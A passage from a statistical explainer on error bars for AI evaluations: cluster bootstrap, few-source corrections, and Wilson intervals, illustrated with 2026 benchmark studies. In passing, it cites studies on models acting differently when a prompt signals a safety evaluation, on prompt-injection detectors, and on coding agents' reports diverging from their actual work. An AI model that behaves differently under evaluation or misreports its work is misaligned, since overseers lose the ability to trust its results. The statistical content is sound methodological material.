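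Because the two numbers multiply, even a small correlation can matter in a large source. Qiu compared evaluations of 40 SWE-bench tasks, where the correlation ρ between tasks from the same repository is typically 0.034. The score's standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. The two-repository evaluation was as precise as one with about 26 random tasks.

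How the items are produced strongly affects ρ. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.20. Machine-generated questions can be much more alike than students in one class, who share a teacher but are still different people. *DiagnosticIQ*, the industrial maintenance benchmark, has a ρ of 0.87 to 0.91. Its software turns each expert-written rule into dozens of questions by varying the triggering conditions, the wrong answers and the wording.

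The value of ρ also depends on the model and the scoring method. Across 129 coding systems tested on the same SWE-bench tasks, Qiu found that most values lay between 0.007 and 0.073. With 20 tasks per repository, this range gives design effects from 1.1 to 2.4. On GSM-Symbolic, ρ was 0.74 for single attempts but about 0.28 when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, although the second estimate was very noisy.

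Averaging more attempts per task, by contrast, raises ρ, because it removes noise within sources and leaves the differences between them. With 400 attempts per task instead of four, the design effect in the repository example would rise from 3.5 to about 4.2, even though the interval would shrink slightly, from ±9.2 to ±8.9 points. A high design effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean an evaluation is imprecise.

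The correction can also be small even when the sources are large. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Clustering by subject raised the standard error of the top model's lead by only 3%, from 0.00402 to 0.00414, although the average subject has almost 250 questions.

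This is partly because MMLU makes up only a sixth of the score, and the audit left the other five benchmarks unclustered. It is also because 0.00414 is the standard error of a difference between two models, and subjects that are hard for both models have little effect on that difference. After clustering, the correlation between the two models' scores rose from 0.567 to 0.759. If both scores are about equally variable, these figures imply that clustering lengthened each model's own error bar by about 38%, and that almost all of the increase canceled out in the comparison.

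The same subjects can matter much more for single scores. Yang and Chen also tested five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 math problems. When they resampled individual questions, MMLU accounted for only 9.0% of the variance of the combined score, because it has so many questions. When they resampled whole subjects, its share was 86.7%. If GSM8K's contribution was unchanged, the standard error of the combined score must have grown to roughly 2.6 times its original size. The larger standard error is appropriate only if a new version of MMLU could cover different subjects, because if the 57 subjects are fixed, they are strata.

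Even for leads, the correction is not always negligible. The third-ranked model's lead was 1.81 standard errors when Yang and Chen resampled questions and 1.61 when they resampled subjects. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so only the first result is significant. But a bootstrap version of the clustered test gave a p-value of 0.0497, so the result is borderline.

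## The cluster bootstrap: resampling whole sources

The clustered standard error applies to averages, whose error is a sum of separate contributions from each source. Many evaluation results aren't averages, including the ratings that some leaderboards fit to head-to-head comparisons and the scores often used to measure how reliably a detector ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. The cluster bootstrap gives error bars for such results without a new formula. It works like the ordinary bootstrap but draws whole sources instead of single items.

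### The algorithm

For an evaluation with G sources:

1. Draw G sources at random with replacement.
2. Collect every observation from each drawn source. A source drawn twice contributes all its observations twice.
3. Recompute the entire statistic on this artificial dataset.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, or their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

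*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a short proof that resampling whole sources works for averages as the number of sources grows. Everything from one source can be treated as a single long observation, so items within a source may depend on each other in any way. If the sources are independent, so are these long observations, and ordinary bootstrap theory applies to them.

In the small dataset from the previous section, a model got 3, 3, 0 and 1 questions right on four passages with three questions each. The cluster bootstrap draws four whole passages with replacement. The number of right answers on one drawn passage has a variance of 6.75/4, so the total over four draws has a variance of 6.75. The standard error of the model's accuracy is therefore √6.75/12, or 0.217, which matches the result of the clustered formula before its correction for the number of sources. The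 ordinary bootstrap, which draws 12 single questions, gives 0.142.

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 256 outcomes are 17% and 100%. The formula's interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of 58%, runs from 16% to 101%. The bootstrap interval can't go below 0% or above 100%, but four passages are too few to make either interval trustworthy.

Using a finite number of draws adds some noise to the interval. With 1,000 draws, the lower end of the interval is roughly the 25th smallest result, and for a roughly normal statistic it typically moves by about 0.08 standard errors if the analyst runs the bootstrap again. With 10,000 draws, it moves by less than 0.03. More draws usually take little compute because they reuse stored scores rather than running the model again. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), an evaluation of models that predict what happens next in a video, 10,000 draws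 took about 35 seconds.

### Duplicated sources and unequal sizes

If the statistic uses source labels, each copy of a duplicated source needs its own label. Suppose the bootstrap draws passages A, A, C and D. Passage B had the same score as A, so this resample should give the same results as the original data. With separate labels for the two copies of A, the clustered standard error is 0.217, as in the original. If both copies keep the label A, the software treats them as one passage with six questions, and the standard error rises to 0.262. The average of the passage averages also changes, from 58% to 44%, because A counts once instead of twice.

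*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a bootstrap that draws from 20 items, attaches all 84 model responses to each item drawn, gives every drawn copy a new identifier and then refits a regression.

Sources of unequal size raise another issue. In a 100-question benchmark with nine passages of five questions and one of 55, the bootstrap leaves out the large passage in about 35% of draws, which leaves 50 questions. In another 19% it draws the large passage twice, giving 150 questions. The score is therefore a ratio in which both parts vary:

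$$\bar s^{*}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,T_c}{\sum_c w_c\,m_c}$$

w_c is the number of times the bootstrap drew source c, T_c is the source's total score and m_c is its number of items. Dividing by the original 100 questions every time would be a mistake, because the score would then vary with the size of the resampled dataset.

Averaging the passage scores instead would keep the denominator constant but change the quantity being measured. If the model gets 90% on the large passage and 60% on each of the others, it scores 76.5% per question but only 63% per passage. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) states the rule that clustering changes what the bootstrap draws but not how the reported score is weighted.

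For a ratio like this, the analyst needs only two totals per source. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) compares forecasting methods on 21,146 time windows from a smaller number of simulated trajectories. It stores how many windows each trajectory has and how many of them each method won, so each bootstrap draw only has to add up these counts.

In some draws, a rate's denominator may be zero, which leaves the rate undefined. *MisleadQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with misleading context, computes some rates only on a subset of items that differs from model to model. It includes a model in the analysis only if that model's subset covers at least 20 sources, and it leaves a draw's result undefined if any model's rate is undefined. If it dropped only the affected model, the average would cover different sets of models in different draws.

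### Percentile and studentized intervals

The interval in step 5 is a percentile interval. It needs no standard error, which makes it convenient for complicated statistics. The main alternative is the studentized interval, also called the bootstrap-t. It uses the draws to find out how many standard errors the interval should extend, instead of assuming 1.96. For each artificial dataset, the analyst computes both the score s̄* and its clustered standard error SE*, then forms

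$$t^*=\frac{\bar s^*-\bar s}{\mathrm{SE}^*}$$

The 95% interval runs from s̄ − t*₀.₉₇₅ × SE to s̄ − t*₀.₀₂₅ × SE, where the subscripts mark percentiles of the t* values and SE is the clustered standard error of the real data. If the standard error is unreliable, the t* values spread more widely and the interval lengthens. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) notes that the usual theory favors studentizing for a similar reason.

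The theory assumes that SE* is positive and stable. In 18 of the 256 draws from the tiny dataset, all four passages have the same score, so SE* is zero and t* is undefined. The regression on 20 items in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence* had a milder form of this problem. For one of its two main effects, on how often models complied with harmful requests, the standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the studentized bootstrap gave 0.18, although the effect kept its sign in 99.5% of draws. In a few draws, compliance varied so little that the standard errors became unstable. For the other main effect, on refusals, the percentile interval excluded zero but the studentized p-value was 0.062.

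The study reports 0.025 as its main result for harmful compliance. Its explanation of the instability is plausible, but such wide disagreement among three reasonable methods is a reason to be cautious about an effect estimated from 20 items.

*Prediction or Persistence?* concludes that a studentized interval would change nothing, because the average over bootstrap draws was within 0.00007 of the original value for all 14 of its statistics. Comparing these values is worthwhile, but it only detects bias. A skewed bootstrap distribution can also make percentile intervals inaccurate, even when its average matches the original value.

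A percentile interval can have zero width. If a model never changes its answer on any sampled item, the rate of changed answers is zero in every artificial dataset too. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), which tests how vision models choose physics experiments, warns that an interval of 0 to 0 doesn't mean the true rate is zero.

### When to use it instead of the formula

As with the ordinary bootstrap, the extra work is worthwhile mainly for statistics other than plain averages.

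One example is the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Each comparison involves two observations, often from different sources, so the simple residual totals of the clustered formula don't apply. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) studies detectors that use an AI agent's internal activations to spot malicious instructions on its screen. To get an interval for the AUC, it repeats the following procedure 1,000 times: draw 20 test trajectories with replacement, pool all their steps and recompute the AUC. The paper notes that this interval doesn't reflect variation in the detector, the split between training and test data, or the pool of attack templates, because all three stay fixed.

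*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) recommends bootstrapping the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall, because it isn't a simple proportion and has no readily available formula for its interval. The bootstrap also works for medians and for quantities read from a fitted curve, such as the task length at which an agent's predicted success rate falls to 50%. For a fitted curve, the analyst refits it on each artificial dataset and reads off the new value.

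Recomputing the entire statistic also means resampling before averaging across categories. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark on gaps in descriptions of research ideas, resamples repositories, papers and projects before computing its metrics. To compare two models, the analyst scores both on the same sources for each draw and subtracts the scores, so the interval describes the difference between the models.

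A cluster bootstrap requires the individual results and their source labels. For one set of tests, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) kept only the overall rates from 670 responses to 52 prompts, so a cluster bootstrap was impossible. It instead used an interval that treats the data as 52 observations. This is cautious because it assumes that repeated responses to a prompt add no information.

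### Choosing what to resample

The right unit depends on the target population. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboard rankings, likewise ties the choice between pooled, stratified and cluster resampling to how coding tasks entered a benchmark. Once the evaluator has decided that new sources would replace the old ones, the unit should be large enough that separate units are independent. For an AI agent, whose steps depend on earlier ones, the smallest sensible unit is usually the trajectory. If several trajectories attempt the same task, even that is too small. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares agents' reports with the actual state of their work. One of its analyses has 284 measurements, taken at different points in work on 72 software issues. It first combines the measurements for each issue and then resamples the 72 issues. (A single long trajectory has nothing else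 to resample at this level, and needs the block bootstrap instead.)

Testing several versions of a model on the same cases can also inflate the number of independent observations. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests a model that predicts a robot's movements, trained several times from different random starting points, or seeds. Treating every combination of seed and trajectory as a separate observation made intervals 1.42 times narrower on average than resampling trajectories, and changed one of 16 conclusions.

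For simulated survey respondents, the shared source is the prompt. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) examines language models that answer questions as people with given demographics. Each persona has only four attributes, so 500 respondents come from 57 to 120 distinct prompts. A model answers the same prompt almost identically each time. Resampling prompts rather than individual respondents made the intervals 1.6 to 3.5 times as wide. All 20 clustered intervals still excluded zero, so the conclusions didn't change.

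### Memory probes in chains of shopping sessions

The largest difference in these 2026 comparisons comes from a test of visual memory. In *DMV-Bench*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents browse an online furniture store where each product photo contained a small unrelated object, such as a red baseball cap. An agent went through up to 50 shopping sessions in a row, with its context erased after each one, so only a separate memory system carried information forward. The agent then had to find earlier products from a description of the object in the photo.

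Every such request, or probe, is one item. Probes from the same chain share a browsing history and the contents of the memory system, so Tang and colleagues resampled chains. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and chains of 15 sessions, there were 25,196 probes but only 22 chains:

| Memory system | Success rate | 95% interval, resampling probes | 95% interval, resampling chains | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
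| DualMem | 71.3% | 70.7–71.9 | 70.3–72.3 | 1.7 |
| M2A-lite | 61.9% | 61.3–62.5 | 60.2–63.5 | 2.8 |
| Caption | 50.5% | 49.9–51.2 | 49.5–51.5 | 1.5 |
| WorldMM-lite | 38.2% | 37.6–38.9 | 37.0–39.4 | 1.8 |
| MMA-lite | 35.8% | 35.2–36.4 | 31.3–39.4 | 6.8 |

For MMA-lite, the chain-level interval is about seven times as wide as the naive one, so the 25,196 probes carry about as much information as 550 independent ones. With an average of 1,145 probes per chain, the design effect formula shows that a within-chain correlation (ρ) of only about 0.04 is enough to widen the interval this much.

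All five systems received the same browsing histories and probes, yet the correction ranges from 1.5 to 6.8, so an evaluator can't estimate it for one system and apply it to the others. In the other tests with chains of five, ten or 15 sessions, the ratio was between about 1.3 and 2.8.

The correction affects some comparisons more than others. The naive intervals for WorldMM-lite and MMA-lite are clearly separate, but at the chain level one interval lies entirely inside the other. DualMem's 9.4-point lead over M2A-lite remains statistically significant at the chain level. Tang and colleagues tested it by flipping the signs of the chains' differences in every possible combination, and got a p-value below one in a million.

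Their trial with 50 sessions had only five chains, and resampling chains shrank the Caption system's interval from 4.0 points to 0.6. The interval shrank because there were too few sources, so its narrowness is not evidence of precision.

### Rankings of research proposals

The correction was much smaller in Wang, Yuan and colleagues' *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for proposing research ideas. Four models each wrote one proposal for each of 200 groups of related papers. An AI judge compared every pair of proposals within a group, which gave six pairs per group and 1,200 in all. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Wang and colleagues counted the two judgments as one observation, because treating them as independent would have doubled the apparent sample size.

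They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θ_i such that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

The six comparisons in a group aren't independent, because they concern the same papers and each proposal appears in three of them. Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals by 11% for GPT-5.2 and by 20–27% for the other three models. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 draws with either method.

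The ranking held because neighboring models differed by at least 0.52 in strength, while the widest group-level interval was 0.33 from end to end. With the same 27%, the ranking might not hold on a leaderboard with closer scores.

The handling of unclear comparisons mattered more. Wang and colleagues left 250 of the 1,200 comparisons out of the main fit because the judge called at least one tie or changed its preference when the order of the proposals changed. If all 250 had gone to the lower-ranked model, first and second place would have switched, and so would third and fourth. Resampling groups can't reveal this uncertainty, because every artificial dataset also leaves out the unclear comparisons. A second judge from a different company did produce the same ranking.

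### Conversations between models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond to one another in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*. In each conversation, one model replied to a forum post and a second model replied to the first. The full dataset has 940,000 conversations, but one comparison involved only five pairings of models. Conversations from the same pairing aren't independent evidence about how models in general behave, so the researchers resampled whole pairings. The resulting intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those from resampling individual conversations.

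That figure probably overstates the effect of the pairings, because the bootstrap also redrew conversations within each selected pairing. If all conversations were independent and each pairing had the same number of them, drawing five pairings would contribute 80% of the naive variance on average, and redrawing conversations would add another 100%. The interval would then be about 1.34 (√1.8) times the naive width, even though the pairings made no difference.

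### When the sources are related

The cluster bootstrap, like the clustered formula, gives intervals that are too short if the sources come in groups. Suppose that in the tiny dataset, passages A and B come from one book and C and D from another. Resampling books instead of passages raises the standard error from 0.217 to 0.295, although two books are far too few for a reliable estimate. When several templates come from the same seed question, as in GSM-Symbolic, the evaluator should resample the seed questions.

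Items can also share more than one thing. *2d-fet-bench* (2026) has 128 tasks in designing transistors on images of material flakes. Grouping tasks by specification gives 104 groups, while grouping tasks linked by shared source images gives 82. Joining tasks that share either leaves 61 groups. Tasks in the same group may have nothing directly in common, because one task can share an image with a second, which shares a specification with a third. The largest group has 31 tasks, almost a quarter of the benchmark. The study uses the 104 specification groups for its main check and notes that different images might show the same physical specimen.

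Errors in the group labels are easy to miss because the bootstrap runs normally with any grouping. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep questions that relied on the same documents together when splitting data for training and testing. An early version of their code took the group label from the start of each question's identifier, which recorded the number of reasoning steps. It produced 120 groups, while the correct labels gave 18,534. Wrong labels would undermine a cluster bootstrap in the same way.

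Repeating the bootstrap with broader groups is a practical check. *SameFact* (2026), which tests whether models respond consistently to the same safety facts in different formats, first resampled matched pairs of items and then the 43 template families they came from. Its main conclusions held. They also held when it left out one family at a time, except for one model's effect that was already close to zero. *MisleadQA* repeated its analysis with 132 broader groups instead of its 489 sources.

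If the smaller sources are independent, combining them should leave the interval about the same length on average. In *Prediction or Persistence?*, resampling the people who appear in the videos gave wider intervals than resampling the videos. The study reports the video-level intervals, on the grounds that videos account for nearly all the dependence. But the extra width suggests that results from videos of the same person are still correlated, and the wider intervals are safer for claims about new people. The intervals for the main effects excluded zero with either method.

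This check becomes unreliable as the groups get broader, because fewer of them remain. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared AI agents with and without instructions to act as a particular kind of scientist. Across 36 comparisons, resampling items gave three intervals that excluded zero, while resampling whole subject categories gave seven. The paper describes the second method as unstable with fewer than eight groups. An evaluator who resampled categories to be cautious would have reported more than twice as many significant effects.

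## Few sources, unequal sources and small test sets

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both understate uncertainty when there are few sources, as the unstable results in *Scientific Agents* suggest. With very few sources, they can be worse than ignoring the sources.

### Why few sources give short intervals

The clustered formula uses the observed score s̄ in place of the true average μ. Because s̄ is calculated from the same sources, their averages tend to lie closer to it than to μ. With G sources of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G times the true variance, which is 25% too small with four sources and 2% too small with 50. Multiplying the estimate by G/(G − 1) removes this bias. The cluster bootstrap has the same bias because, for an average, it reproduces the uncorrected formula.

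The corrected variance is right on average but can be far off in a single evaluation. With four sources whose averages follow a normal distribution, the standard error comes out at less than half its correct size about one time in seven. The interval therefore needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. The usual choice is the critical value of Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the noise in the standard error itself. For equal-sized sources with normally distributed averages, the numbers are:

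| Sources | Coverage of ±1.96 uncorrected standard errors | Coverage with the G/(G − 1) factor | t critical value needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 12.71 |
| 4 | 81% | 86% | 3.18 |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 94% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 94% | 94% | 2.01 |

In the dataset of four passages, the standard error with the G/(G − 1) factor was 0.25. Multiplying it by the critical value of 3.18 gives a half-width of 0.80, compared with 0.43 before either correction. The interval around the score of 58% runs from −21% to 138%. It includes every possible accuracy, so we learn almost nothing from it about how the model would do on new passages.

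The correction is much smaller in the example with 12 repositories. The interval there was ±9.2 points, on the assumption that the evaluator knew the variances. If the evaluator has to estimate them from the 12 repositories, the critical value is 2.20 and the interval widens to about ±10.3 points.

### When one source dominates

The factor G/(G − 1) is exact only for sources of equal size. In the 100-question benchmark with nine passages of five questions and one of 55, suppose the model's accuracy is 20 points higher on the large passage than on the other questions. Its accuracy there is only 9 points above the overall score, because the large passage makes up 55% of that score. The formula squares the 9 points, so it understates the large passage's contribution to the variance.

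Two other corrections adjust each source according to its share of the items, w_c. CR2 divides the source's residual total by √(1 − w_c). CR3 divides it by 1 − w_c and then multiplies the variance by (G − 1)/G. CR stands for "cluster-robust", and the version with only the G/(G − 1) factor is CR1. For an average, CR3 equals the jackknife, which leaves out one source at a time and measures how far the score moves. When all sources have the same size, the three corrections agree, and each gives 0.25 for the tiny dataset.

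They disagree about the benchmark with the large passage. Suppose the ten passage averages are independent and equally variable, as they would be if the model always got a passage's questions all right or all wrong. The typical standard error, computed as the square root of the average variance estimate, then compares with the correct one as follows:

| Method | Typical standard error, as a share of the correct one |
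|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 54% |
| CR1 | 57% |
| CR2 | 74% |
| CR3 | 101% |

If the questions on a passage were uncorrelated and equally noisy, CR2 would be unbiased and CR3 would be about 24% too large, but the evaluator would then hardly need to cluster. CR3 is the safer choice when one source dominates and its items are alike.

Even after the bias is removed, the standard error can be unreliable. G − 1 degrees of freedom is too many when one source supplies most of the estimate. The analyst can instead calculate how much the variance estimate would fluctuate under a simple model of the data, then use the t distribution that matches. The adjusted degrees of freedom are nine for ten equal passages. With the large passage, they fall to about 1.1 for CR3, because nearly all the information about variance comes from a single comparison between that passage and the rest. The critical value for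 one degree of freedom is 12.7, so the interval is too wide to be useful even with ten passages.

These corrections can make an interval wide enough without making it informative. As Qiu points out, they still rely on the sources in the analyzed sample, and so does the wild cluster bootstrap, another common remedy for having few clusters.

### What happens with real evaluation results

Qiu's GSM-Symbolic experiment also tested the cluster bootstrap, using four designs that drew problems from 100 templates, ten templates or two numbers in between. The model answered 20 versions of each template 64 times each. Qiu drew 1,000 artificial evaluations for each design from this pool of answers. Every evaluation had 100 problems, 16 attempts per problem and the same mix of difficulty levels, so the designs differed only in the number of templates. The true score was the model's score on the whole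 pool.

| Design | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the naive interval | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 version each | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 templates, 2 versions each | 3.88 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 templates, 5 versions each | 6.62 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 templates, 10 versions each | 9.24 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The cluster bootstrap corrects most of the problem with 50 or 20 templates. With ten, its interval misses the true score three times as often as it should. Even ten overstates the effective sample size, because the fixed mix of difficulty levels meant four templates at one level and three at each of the other two. If the bootstrap draws separately within each level, its variance estimate is about 30% too small on average.

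SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories, gave a more extreme result. Qiu took the public results of 129 coding systems and drew evaluations of 40 tasks each:

| Design | Standard deviation, relative to 40 random tasks | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 repositories, 5 tasks each | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 4 repositories, 10 tasks each | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| 2 repositories, 20 tasks each | 1.25 | 0.53 |
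| 1 repository, 40 tasks | 1.16 | 0.00 |

In the bottom row, there is only one repository, so every draw returns the same 40 tasks and the interval has zero width. The naive interval, which ignores repositories, still contained the true score 83% of the time.

With two repositories, a bootstrap draw can only give the first one's average, the second one's average or a mixture of the two, so the percentile interval runs from one repository's average to the other's. If those averages are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, the interval contains the distribution's center half the time, which is close to the 53% in the table.

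In the top row, eight repositories gave a slightly more stable score than 40 random tasks. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so a design that uses eight of them is close to a stratified sample with a fixed mix of repositories. In a random draw of 40 tasks, the mix varies.

Choosing repositories with equal probability also made the average score 3 to 4 points lower than the score on all 500 tasks, because large repositories counted for less. Standard errors don't include this shift. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of it and lowered the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design.

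### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

An evaluation with two repositories contains almost no information about how much repositories differ, but earlier evaluations may contain plenty. Qiu therefore estimates the intraclass correlation ρ from other data and uses it to lengthen the naive interval:

1. Collect item-level results from earlier systems on the same benchmark, or run a pilot with several items from each of at least 15 sources.
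2. Estimate ρ from those results.
3. Run the new evaluation and compute its naive standard error.
4. Multiply it by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per source.

On GSM-Symbolic, the ρ of 0.74 came from pilots based on 15 original questions. Qiu tested the widened intervals on templates from the other 85 questions. For pass@1, the model's average success rate on a single attempt, coverage was between 0.93 and 0.98 on the designs with fewer than 100 templates. On SWE-bench, coverage was 0.94 to 0.95, even with a single repository.

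A team can also use the borrowed ρ when choosing items for an evaluation. Suppose it wants the standard deviation of a 100-problem score to be at most 4 points. From pilot data, Qiu predicted standard deviations of 2.6, 3.9, 6.4 and 9.1 points for the four GSM-Symbolic designs, so 50 templates would be enough. The standard deviations in separate test data were 2.6, 3.9, 6.5 and 9.1 points. These predictions used the full sampling formula, which includes finite-population corrections. The simpler factor in step 4 is correct for widening the naive standard error, because that standard error contains no such corrections.

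A pilot can take more model calls than the evaluation itself. The 15-question pilot took 2,560 calls, while a 100-problem evaluation with 16 attempts per problem takes 1,600. A pilot is worthwhile only if a team reuses ρ, for example to compare many checkpoints of one model. Smaller pilots predicted less accurately. With six questions, the error in the predicted standard deviation ranged from −38% to +20% over most trials. Using public results avoids the extra calls. On SWE-bench, three earlier submissions gave predictions nearly as good as ten.

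The method assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. Among the SWE-bench submissions, the usual range of ρ extended to twice the typical pilot estimate of 0.037. For a system with ρ that high, an interval based on the pilot estimate would be about 16% too narrow with 20 tasks per repository. If the new system's results cover enough repositories, an evaluator can detect some of this error by re-estimating ρ from them. The GSM-Symbolic experiment used only one model, so it provides no evidence that ρ carries over between models.

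The remedy fails for pass@16, the share of problems that at least one of 16 attempts solves. Coverage after widening was only 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 between pilots. With 16 attempts per problem, each pilot problem provides only one success or failure for pass@16, but a fairly precise success rate for pass@1. A pilot with 24 questions raised coverage to 0.88 and 0.82, so more data helps but may not be enough. Qiu couldn't rule out that the widening factor also omits some feature of the sampling design, and advises evaluators to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

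In an earlier version of the analysis, pass@16 coverage was slightly better, at 0.87 and 0.80. Qiu had split the templates into pilot and test sets separately at each difficulty level. Because an easy and a hard template can come from the same original question, between 28 and 37 questions ended up in both sets. Splitting by original question lowered the coverage to the figures above, though part of the drop may have come from having fewer distinct questions in the pilot. The pass@1 results barely changed.

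### Small sets of right-or-wrong items

Confidence intervals from small test sets can be unreliable even when every item has its own source. The naive interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), whose normal approximation can be poor in small samples. If a model gets 20 of 20 questions right, the naive standard error is zero and the 95% interval is 100% to 100%. If it gets 18 right, the interval runs from 77% to 103%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems, zero-width intervals and intervals that extend past 100%, in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

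Both problems arise because the naive formula estimates the noise from the observed score. The Wilson interval instead asks which true accuracies θ are compatible with the observed score θ̂, using the noise that each θ would produce. It contains every θ for which

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Solving this as a quadratic equation in θ gives, with z = 1.96,

$$\frac{\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

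The Wilson interval never extends below 0% or above 100%. For 20 right answers out of 20, it is 84% to 100%, and for 18 out of 20, it is 70% to 97%.

The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown accuracy, and updates it with the data. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, the updated distribution after S right answers out of n is a Beta with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. The interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For 18 right answers out of 20, that is again about 70% to 97%.

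Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with independent items and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. The naive 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. The ordinary bootstrap also did poorly, while the Wilson and Beta-Bernoulli intervals covered the true accuracy at close to their stated rate.

Arawjo ran a similar comparison while building evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval method to suit the data. It used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size. Average coverage for right-or-wrong items was:

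| Items | Naive interval | Ordinary bootstrap | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

These results explain the warning against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. They are consistent with Indeed's simulation, in which the bootstrap worked well with 100 items, because Indeed's model had a true accuracy of 70% and the bootstrap performs worst near 0% and 100%. A model that solves 2% of items will fail all 15 items in a small test about 74% of the time, and every bootstrap dataset then contains only failures. In the worst combination, the bootstrap interval covered the true rate only 17% of the time, compared with 91% for the Wilson interval.

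When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results instead, the bootstrap did better, with 85.5% coverage at 15 items and 95.3% at 100. The bootstrap is therefore riskiest for tests with very low or very high scores, which include many safety tests of rare behavior. For the difference between two models on the same right-or-wrong items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adjusts the counts slightly before applying a formula based on the normal distribution. Its coverage stayed above 90% in every simulated case, while the bootstrap's coverage averaged 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100.

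The Wilson interval is still unsuitable for items that share sources because, like the naive interval, it treats them as independent. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with groups of related questions, the Wilson interval, the ordinary bootstrap and Miller's clustered standard error all had the wrong coverage in small samples. Their comparison is incomplete, however, because it paired the clustered standard error with normal critical values and did not include CR2 or CR3. They tried t critical values when comparing two models on independent items, which improved coverage but produced intervals more than 100 points wide in the smallest samples.

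### Twenty items and a rare outcome

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, the study whose p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18 under a studentized cluster bootstrap, had both few sources and rare outcomes. It tested whether a model's later training changes how the model behaves when a prompt mentions a safety evaluation. It had 1,680 responses from two versions of the model, but only 20 items.

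Only 48 of the trained version's 840 responses were harmful compliance, and 29 of those came from a single item. About 36% of bootstrap draws leave out that item, and with it most of the events that the regression depends on. This helps explain the unstable standard errors. The regression failed altogether in 26 of 1,000 draws.

The study's preferred p-value of 0.025 uses a normal approximation for 20 unequal items. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would raise it to about 0.037, and the concentration of events in one item suggests that 19 is too many. The bootstrap's 0.18 may be too pessimistic, but it is unstable because the result really does depend heavily on a few items.

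The study also fitted a Bayesian model. Its interval for the effect, −1.80 to −0.51 on the log-odds scale, was even narrower than the clustered regression's, which was roughly −1.85 to −0.13. This was partly because the model assumed that the effect of training and framing was the same size for every item, though it let items differ in how often they led to harmful responses. According to the study, its method of computing the interval also understates the uncertainty in small samples.

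### Bayesian hierarchical models

In a hierarchical model, each source has its own success rate for its items, and these rates come from a common distribution whose center and spread are unknown. The analyst assigns priors to both and updates them with the data. The result is a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the priors are right. A confidence interval is defined differently, but simulations can measure the coverage of either.

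The version that Bowyer and colleagues propose for right-or-wrong items has two unknowns: the overall accuracy θ and a number d that controls how similar the sources are. The success rate of source t is

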